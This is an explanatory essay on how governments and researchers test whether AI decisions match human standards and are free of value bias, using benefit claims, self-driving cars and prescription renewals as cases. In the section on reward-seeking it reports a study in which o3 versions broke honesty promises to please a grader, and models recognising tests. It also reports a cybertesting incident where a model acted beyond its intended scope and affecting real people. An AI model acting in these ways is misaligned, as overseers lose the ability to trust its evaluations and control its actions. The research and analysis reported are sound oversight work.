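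They propose to treat public attitudes as evidence in deliberation, comparing them with people's behaviour and with ethical principles and revising whatever doesn't fit. They adapt this from John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium". They would ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however many people shared it. Where reasonable people disagree, they would give public attitudes more weight.

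This is a better guide than a raw survey, but nobody can observe what the public would think after perfect reflection, and thoughtful people may still disagree at the end. Someone then needs the authority to settle the matter. For a disability benefit, Parliament and the appeal tribunals already have it. (Researchers who test whether language models make the same moral choices as people have no such authority to consult.)

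A legitimate procedure can also produce an unjust rule, as the American Fugitive Slave Act shows. The law should probably set the standard for the AI, while human rights limit what the law may require of it and citizens remain free to argue that the law is wrong. An AI that followed a cruel benefit law exactly would have no value bias by the law's standard, but Petrie could still object to the law.

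*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased morally demands something of other people, such as repairing it or compensating its victims, and that such demands need a public justification. The paper uses this argument to criticize campaigners who impose egalitarian definitions of bias on others. The same reasoning applies to an agency that calls its AI unbiased, because the agency is asking claimants to accept refusals based on a standard they may not share.

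### Should an AI be less biased than people?

Officials are biased too, so some people would hold an AI only to the human standard. The agency could then use its AI as long as it treated no group of claimants worse than officials do. If the agency rejected the AI for a bias that officials share, claimants would still face that bias and would lose whatever the AI does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions scholars who argue that algorithms promote fairness by reducing bias. It also reports Albright's finding that judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

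Even this comparison requires a choice of measure. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 12 per cent of qualified claimants with fluctuating conditions and 4 per cent of the others, while the AI wrongly refuses 10 and 3 per cent. With the AI, the gap between the groups narrows from eight percentage points to seven, but the ratio of their error rates rises from 3 to 3.3. Both groups are better off with the AI, so it would be odd to reject it because of the ratio.

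Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach argue against treating human bias as a reason to trust AI decisions in the Carnegie Council's *Mapping AI & Equality, Part 3* (2022). They accept that an AI may sometimes make better recommendations than a deeply prejudiced person, but warn that it may have its own biases or overlook facts that a person would notice. They also observe that manufacturers cite claims of greater accuracy when arguing for exemption from some kinds of liability. They are right to be suspicious of this, because a supplier whose software is less biased than officials can still compensate the people it harms. Their solution of combining the computer's output with experts' insights is less convincing, because in experiments where the AI performed better than people, human input often made its results worse.

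One stronger reason to ask more of an AI than of a person is scale. An official who distrusts claimants without recent appointments affects only the claims she handles, and Petrie may get a different official if she claims again. An AI with the same tendency applies it to every claimant and will probably refuse Petrie both times. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, similarly argue that someone turned down by one bank's software for an arbitrary reason can go elsewhere, but if every bank uses the same software, she can't borrow at all.

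An AI is also easier to audit than an official. The agency can run 10,000 old claims through the software twice, changing only the gap in appointments, and see how many points the gap takes off the score. This test would be much harder to run on an official, who would remember the files and may not know why she scored them as she did. If the test finds a fault, the agency can correct the software for everyone at once, whereas it would have to retrain thousands of officials one by one. It seems fair to expect more of a decision-maker whose faults are easy to find and fix.

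But if an AI and an official have the same faults, the AI's are easier to find and fix, which is a reason to prefer the AI. It is also more a reason to require continued improvement of the AI than to refuse to use it. Scale is a reason for caution at the start, when an unnoticed fault could affect thousands of people. A sensible agency would therefore require its AI to do at least as well as officials for every group it can measure, start the AI on a small share of claims, and keep reducing any bias it can correct at a reasonable cost, even after the AI does better than the officials.

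### What "managed" should mean

Some people want humans to answer for hard decisions "until" an AI's makers can manage its value bias. That condition can't reasonably require an AI that is unbiased by every standard. Managing bias should mean measuring it, keeping it within a tolerance that those responsible have justified in public, continuing to monitor it, and correcting it when it exceeds that tolerance.

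Petrie's agency couldn't measure bias from appeals alone, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. It could ask experienced tribunal judges to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's scores. This would compare the AI with the law as the tribunals apply it, rather than with the habits of past officials. The sample would need enough people from each group to estimate the AI's error rate for that group. If the AI had wrongly refused 20 of 400 qualified claimants with fluctuating conditions, the best estimate of its error rate would be 5 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from 3 to 8 per cent.

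The tolerance might be that the AI must not wrongly refuse a larger share of any group than officials do, and that no group's rate of wrongful refusals may be more than two percentage points above the average. The minister would have to publish and explain these limits, and say how many wrongful grants she would accept in return. People could reasonably think two points was too many, and they could take that objection to her.

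European standards may leave much of this to companies and agencies. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft European standard issued by the German standards body in 2026, sets requirements for "managing bias" under the AI Act. The bias it covers includes whatever is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a related draft, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't say what level is acceptable. An agency could comply with both drafts and still choose a tolerance that claimants would reject. Standards bodies might not be the right ones to choose it either. *Standardised bias?*, an article on their role under the AI Act, raises doubts about their legitimacy and the task's feasibility.

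Amsterdam's experience shows why monitoring has to continue after software passes its tests. The city developed an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for an employee to investigate further. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, Smart Check used 15 pieces of data. The register also lists "equivalence" as an advantage of the pilot, citing the city's own bias analysis. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), the city found bias during testing and revised the algorithm. When it tried the new version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

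People involved in the project disagreed about it from the beginning. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that de Koning saw it as progress toward a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to claimants' rights. The project's failure shows that a correction that works on old data may not work on new applicants. It also shows that a government can stop in time if it keeps checking and is willing to give up a system it has spent years building. However, the failure of one algorithm doesn't prove de Zwart right about all of them.

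A correction also has to cover people the AI has already refused. If Petrie's agency discovered that its AI had been deducting points for gaps in claimants' appointments, it would have to find everyone who had lost a claim for that reason, decide those claims again, and pay what it owed.

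## How closely AI judgement matches human judgement

Joan Petrie's claim has a right answer under the benefit law, so her agency can check its AI against experienced tribunal judges. Because a moral dilemma has no such answer to check against, researchers who study the values in AI choices look for contradictions between a model's answers or compare its answers with people's. Most of them test large language models, not software built to score benefit claims.

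### When the default decides

Suppose a driver badly injures a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one case, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the other, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the driver should not speak up in either case would leave the deer to suffer in the first and let it die in the second, even though its injuries are the same. Psychologists call this kind of preference for inaction omission bias.

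Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, put 218 pairs of questions like these to 13 language models. They asked each question separately and accepted only "yes" or "no". These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Did nothing both times | Acted both times | Chose the same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
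| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |

A model that acts both times is just as inconsistent as one that never acts. Gemini 2.0 Flash had very little omission bias, but in 23 per cent of pairs it intervened both times, which in the deer's case would mean ordering the killing and also preventing it. Larger models seem less prone to omission bias. Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and the larger one always had less. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49 per cent in the smaller model and 11 per cent in the larger one.

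These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Lee and colleagues selected difficult dilemmas by having a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and keeping the dilemmas on which these characters consistently took opposite sides. On dilemmas drawn at random from the full pool, the average for the eight models in the main experiment was 17 per cent instead of 30. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. Telling them to think step by step lowered the average to 14 per cent, although the share of pairs in which they acted both times rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking a model to answer, argue against its answer and then decide raised the average to 40 per cent. All 13 models are less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

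No people took this test, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than humans. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made that comparison in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, using older models and only 13 paired dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than a representative sample of Americans did. In a second experiment, most models also leaned towards the word "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question. The human participants did not have this bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely cause.

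Lee and colleagues' test can't show whether a model is biased toward answering "no" or toward inaction, because "no" means doing nothing in every question. An engineer trying to fix the model would need to know which of these faults it had.

Omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction, can make an AI's decision about a claimant depend on what happens by default. Suppose Petrie's benefit award comes up for review. An AI with this bias would let her payments stop if they were due to end on Friday unless it renewed them, but would let them continue if they ran until it ended them, even with the same medical report. The agency could catch this by asking the AI both whether to renew each claimant's payments and whether to end them, then giving an official any claim on which the answers conflict. This would only be a minimum check, since an AI that refused everybody would pass it.

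Omission bias may not depart from human values, since people have it too and many moral traditions hold that killing is worse than letting die. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't show either action or inaction to be morally better. But Petrie's entitlement under the benefit law doesn't depend on what happens by default, so the bias is an error in her case, whether or not it is one in the deer case.

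### Whose lives count for more

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then worked out the scale of values that best fitted each model's choices. The fit was closer for more capable models. GPT-4o's scale put lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Few people would defend that ranking, and an AI that used it to allocate medicine would be seriously biased.

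The experiment is weaker evidence of what a model would do with medicine. A forced choice produces a ranking even if the model treats neither option as better. Someone who has to name which of two strangers to save may think their lives equally valuable and name one anyway. If a model slightly favours one option whenever it has no other basis for choosing, thousands of answers will make that tendency look like a precise exchange rate. The scale also cannot record that two options are on a par.

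Another problem is that rewording a question can change the values a model expresses, which makes those values a poor guide to how an AI will treat people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values models seem to express in surveys vary with how the questions are presented. In the omission-bias experiments, changing the default was enough to reverse the outcome a model chose.

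Even a slight bias could matter to claimants if an AI applied it to everyone born in a particular country. An agency could check for this with the same audit that would show whether the AI penalises missed appointments, without asking it to trade American lives for Pakistani ones.

### Precedent or sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with professional judges by giving it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the case was a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetically the case papers portrayed the defendant.

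Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges were strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran point out that law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, so the model resembled people with legal training but little experience of judging. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but failed.

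Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a dispute about which state's law governed a road accident. GPT-5 always reached the correct result under the law as written, while federal judges had done so only about half the time.

It is less clear whether this is the right standard. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces a newspaper comment that the first experiment reveals either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom". Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength. A judge who can be moved by the person in front of her can also notice when a rule would produce an injustice, and some precedents have been terrible.

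But sympathy isn't the same as justice. In this experiment, it depended on the defendant's good or bad attributes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes these attributes as influencing the judges "at the margins". A judge who is lenient with likeable defendants will be harsher with unlikeable ones in the same legal position. The experiment can't show that the judges were correcting an unjust rule, because it varied how likeable the defendant was without varying how just the rule was.

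The best way to decide which side departed from human values is to ask what the law makes relevant. When a court sets a sentence, the law usually requires it to consider remorse, hardship and the effect on a defendant's children. A judge who ignored these would fail at her job, and so would an AI. In an appeal about whether a lower court applied the law correctly, the defendant's charm should not matter, so there the judges have more to explain. Petrie's claim is closer to the appeal. She needs 12 points, and an official who adds the missing two for claimants he likes is unfair to the rest. If the points system is cruel, Parliament can change it for everyone, while a kind official can help only the people whose files he handles.

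Whether an AI counts as "as good as a judge" in these studies depends on the measure. In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-4o would have scored poorly on agreement with federal judges but better than the judges on agreement with precedent. Agreement with human judges can't settle which decision is better when the dispute is about whether those judges were right. The two studies also cover only two disputes, which judges considered as an exercise with nobody's liberty at stake.

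### Reasons that people prefer

In other experiments, people rate an AI's moral reasoning without knowing its source. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults short moral evaluations of people's behaviour, some written by humans and some by GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality the researchers asked about, including intelligence and trustworthiness. They then did better than chance at guessing which ones a computer had written. GPT-4 therefore failed the traditional version of the test, which a machine passes only if people can't tell it apart from a human, perhaps because its evaluations were noticeably better than the human ones.

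In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by a professional philosopher. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These results suggest that machines can produce more than crude moral reasoning. They also suggest that people won't always find an AI's reasons hollow, at least when they don't know where the reasons came from. But the participants were judging pieces of writing, and a well-written justification can accompany a bad decision.

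Suppose the agency sends Petrie one of two letters. An official's letter says curtly that she scored 10 points. The AI's letter acknowledges her pain, goes through each task on the list, and courteously explains the same score. Most readers would prefer the AI's letter. If she deserved 13 points, both letters are wrong by the same amount, and the AI's may do more harm because she is less likely to appeal.

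The letter may also omit the real reason for the score. If the AI took points off for the gap in her appointments but explained the score by how far she can walk, its explanation would be persuasive and false. An audit of the scores could uncover this, unlike a survey of how much readers trusted the letter.

To test moral decisions fairly, rather than the writing that justifies them, researchers would need to hide the justifications and compare the verdicts with a standard that people had agreed on beforehand. This is possible for benefit claims but much harder for letters to an advice column, where readers have little to judge by except the reasoning.

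### Following the developer's rules

Developers increasingly publish documents that describe how their models should behave, which gives outsiders another standard to test against. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and generated 20 test prompts for each rule. It collected responses from 16 models and used other models to judge whether each response followed the rule.

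Ahmed and colleagues' main measure used each company's own model as the judge, on the reasonable view that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as the developer interprets them. Anthropic's models followed their rules in 82 per cent of tests, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. Averaging the verdicts of all three companies' models gave similar scores, which suggests that using a company's own model as the judge didn't inflate its results much. The models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also chose prompts that would draw out violations as well as compliance, so the figures don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

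Some of the failures were caused by the rules themselves. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down. The judges were right under the rule's wording, but CPR instructions would have helped a person without a pulse more than generic advice.

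If an agency writes its own rules for a benefits AI, a low score might mean that the AI isn't following the rules or that the rules are badly written, and somebody has to read the responses to find out which. A high score shows that the AI followed the rules on the prompts tested. If the rules repeat past officials' mistake about what counts as a manageable task, an AI that follows them fully will still be wrong about Petrie.

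### The right answer for the wrong reason

An AI that follows good rules throughout a test may still behave differently in use. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model give identical answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

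In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency "reward-seeking" and describe a way to measure it. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The first copy would keep the promise if it followed only its developers' wishes, but break it if it sought the grader's reward.

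They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training:

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. Either figure alone would be misleading. Someone who tested the later version only after it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty would have found it honest nine times in ten.

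Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers works less well, because capable models may detect the test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. They also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

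The result doesn't show that the AI models people now use break their promises. The o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, o3 is no longer a leading model, and the test covered one kind of coding task. The invented documents may also have affected the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. But newer models show signs of similar tendencies. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it.

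The benefits agency might be unable to tell an AI that applies the law from one that gives whatever answer it predicts a checker will approve. Both could get the same excellent score if tribunal judges examine a few hundred claims before the launch. After the launch, nobody reads most of the files, so most of the second AI's answers no longer need a checker's approval.

Even a leading developer with full access to its own models struggles to rule this out. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models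 were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

The review was fairly brief, drew only on Anthropic's own report, and concerned catastrophes rather than benefit claims. An AI could be unsafe to run a power grid but still good at scoring forms. Still, if the evidence can't establish what goals the most closely studied models have, an agency can't determine an AI's goals from a few hundred test claims.

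Questionnaires about dilemmas also don't measure what a model does when it can act. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the test did not reflect ordinary use.

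### Where checking can do the work

An agency doesn't need to know why its AI gets claims right if it can keep checking that it does. The random samples that tribunal judges decide afresh can also provide this check, as long as the agency keeps drawing them from live claims that the AI has already decided. Because the samples are chosen afterwards, the AI can't behave well only on the claims that will be checked. The judges are then testing the AI's decisions in actual use, which removes much of the problem that Højmark and colleagues describe.

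The judges would need more than the AI's summary of each file, because an AI that aims to satisfy its checkers will do well if its files merely look right. The judges should also hear from claimants directly. Petrie, for example, could tell them why she stopped seeing her doctor.

This kind of evidence could support a claim that the agency has managed its AI's value bias, provided that the decisions are frequent, follow a standard people have already settled, and can be corrected afterwards. Disability claims mostly meet these conditions, although a tribunal that corrects a decision can't return the flat Petrie lost. The experiments on dilemmas and appeals used different tasks and mostly older models, so they don't supply this evidence. The agency can still use them to decide what to look for, such as answers that change with the default.

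Criminal sentencing is harder because judges would disagree with one another about many of the sampled cases. Posner and Saran's first experiment also suggests that the AI and the judges might differ over how much a defendant's character should count. Until someone with authority settles that question, the rate of agreement with judges would show how similar the AI was to them but not whether it was biased. The AI's consistency would still be an advantage, and a court could use the AI to spot unusually harsh or lenient sentences.

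Checking a sample of an AI's decisions helps least with rare and irreversible ones, such as whether to launch a military strike. There may never be a second case to check, and the first mistake could do serious harm. Anyone who delegated such a decision would have to rely on knowing the AI's goals, which current methods can't establish.

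## How equivalence is tested in practice: self-driving cars and prescriptions

An AI's record is most informative when the AI makes many similar decisions and people can see how they turned out. Driving fits this description, as does renewing prescriptions to a lesser extent. Governments have begun to let machines do both, and have had to choose which humans the machine should match and how much evidence would show that it does.

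### Showing that a machine is no worse

Medical researchers often want to know whether a cheaper or more convenient treatment works about as well as the usual one. They run a non-inferiority trial, and Joan Petrie's benefits agency could test its AI in the same way:

1. Choose a human baseline, such as the agency's current officials.
2. Fix a margin before seeing any results. The agency might accept an AI that wrongly refuses up to two percentage points more of the qualified claimants than officials do, because it decides much faster.
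3. Give both of them comparable claims, and work out the difference between their error rates. Then calculate its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the results.
4. Call the AI non-inferior only if even the worst end of that range is inside the margin.

Suppose the officials and the AI each decide 200 claims from people who qualify, and each wrongly refuses ten. Their error rates are identical, but the interval runs from 4.3 points better than the officials to 4.3 points worse, so the AI fails. If each decides 2,000 claims and wrongly refuses 100, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 points either way and the AI passes. A small study that "found no difference" may therefore be very weak evidence of equivalence.

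The margin is a value judgement, like the tolerance for bias. A two-point margin allows up to 20 more wrongful refusals for every 1,000 qualified claimants. Makers also keep changing software, which they mostly don't do with drugs. If the agency compared each new version only with the last one, it could approve five versions in a row that were each a point worse, and end up with software five points below the officials. It should compare every new version with the human baseline.

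Serious harms may be too rare to appear in a trial at all. Statisticians then use the "rule of three": if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. If each case has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

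For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 250 clean cases exclude only rates above about 1.2 per cent, or 12 serious harms per 1,000 people. Excluding a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases.

### Which driver should a car match?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. In judging whether a car can do so, the minister must consult a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, this statement aims to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer than they would be without those cars. The government published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

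Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered three baselines. A self-driving car might have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure because crash statistics cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers have four crashes per million miles and careful ones have two. A self-driving car that has three would be safer than the average driver, but it would put a careful driver's passengers at greater risk than her own driving does.

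The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. According to the Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence, several respondents thought any human benchmark too low, since the public expects far more of railways and airlines than of motorists. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, that draft international rules use the same one, and that asking for more would delay cars that could save lives. (People in its own workshops liked the standard better once they knew it was above the average driver's.)

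The delay argument is good if the cars are as safe as careful drivers, but the harder problem is how the minister would know whether they are.

### Why Britain would test behaviour first

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against one. No self-driving cars operate at scale in Britain, and small trials won't produce enough data for years. Crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash figures would also arrive after the minister had decided whether to authorise the car.

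The rule of three supports the department. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to exclude a death rate above 1.2 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. No company could do that before its cars were allowed on the road.

The draft therefore lists ten principles, most of which describe good driving, such as obeying the Highway Code, staying under control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. Government agencies have already adapted the framework used by driving examiners to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the baseline is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

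The department is wrong to infer that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as such drivers. A driving test works for people partly because a learner who can manage a roundabout will almost certainly also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. Software might drive perfectly in front of an examiner and then fail at something no examiner thought of testing. The department also expects self-driving cars to behave differently from people at times and to bring new risks. A test of behaviour can justify letting some cars onto the road, but only results on the road can show that outcomes are equal. The Act requires the minister to monitor the cars and publish a report on their safety every year.

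The department left three suggested principles out of the draft. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implied, and that other rules could deal better with cyber resilience and explainability. It also left seatbelt checks, software updates and learning from incidents to other parts of the system. Omitting explainability is defensible for driving, because pedestrians mainly want the car not to hit them, although investigators will need to know why a collision happened. Omitting it would be much harder to defend for a benefit refusal, since Petrie can't contest a score without knowing the reasons for it.

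One principle is that self-driving cars should make the roads safer "for all" and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A car that saved many drivers' lives by endangering cyclists would violate this principle, even if it made the roads safer on average.

The Act also settles who is responsible for the driving. Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or developer, which must ensure that it keeps driving safely and legally. If nobody in the car is in charge of it, a licensed operator must deal with problems on the journey. A person in the driving seat who may have to take over is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but can become liable by ignoring a proper request to take control. Regulators can fine the companies or withdraw the authorisation. By naming a responsible company in advance, Parliament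 has avoided much of the responsibility gap that worries philosophers.

### What Waymo's figures compare

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the experience that British trials lack. In September 2026 it reported on 271 million miles driven without a human driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). If 841 is 82 per cent of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185. For serious crashes, Waymo's latest figure is a 95 per cent reduction (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

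An earlier analysis, which Waymo (2026) published in June, covered 220 million miles and found 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's dashboard lists 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. Three is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Waymo's true rate would normally produce nine such crashes over that distance, it would still be more than 80 per cent below the human rate.

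The baseline is the average human crash rate in the areas where Waymo operates. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures include other drivers running into its cars. The British standard is a careful and competent driver, and Waymo's percentage reductions would be smaller against such drivers than against the average. If they had half as many injury crashes as the average, for example, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 64 per cent. Waymo would do worse than them only if they had fewer than 18 per cent of the average number of injury crashes. Nobody has measured their rate, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that Waymo meets the British standard.

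Waymo produced these figures itself, but others have reached similar conclusions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Department for Transport also cites insurance research that used data from Waymo and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

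The results may not hold everywhere. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the favourable average. Austin accounted for about 7 per cent of Waymo's miles up to March 2026, so even a poor record there would barely change the total. British roads differ from Phoenix's more than Austin's do, so the draft principles call for comparisons with British drivers in similar places and circumstances.

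The evidence is very strong that this company's cars injure fewer people in these cities than average drivers do. We can infer little from it about other companies' cars, because they run on different software.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a decision with less visible consequences, whether to renew a prescription. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against Doctronic, a health technology company, as long as the company keeps to a contract. Utah thus gave the AI provisional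 legal authority in order to find out whether that authority was justified.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label. Doctronic's AI checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

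The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

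The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This change was sensible because the original 250 patients could have been spread over some 190 drugs, little more than one patient per drug.

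Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. Doctors thought 31 per cent of the AI's referrals to them were overly cautious. In every 1,000 requests, that would mean:

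| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither doctor thought the AI had enough information to renew | 22 |
| **The AI passed the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| The doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

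Most of the AI's apparent mistakes were overly cautious. Utah's AI office, quoted by TechTarget, called this "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. But the 87 patients had to wait for a doctor they may not have needed, and Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the AI may approve more doubtful renewals than the current 22, and the results from the old settings won't show how many more.

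The method behind the 97 per cent figure also favoured the AI. A second doctor saw a recommendation only if the first had questioned it, so a second opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, and had questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only 596 of the 720, or 83 per cent.

### How much agreement is enough?

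Doctronic's agreement with the state lists "physician concordance" as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. Legion Health runs a similar programme in Utah that renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says that doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's first results would miss the 98 per cent mark on either the 91 or the 97 per cent figure. Without a minimum fixed in advance, officials could decide that any result was good enough after seeing it.

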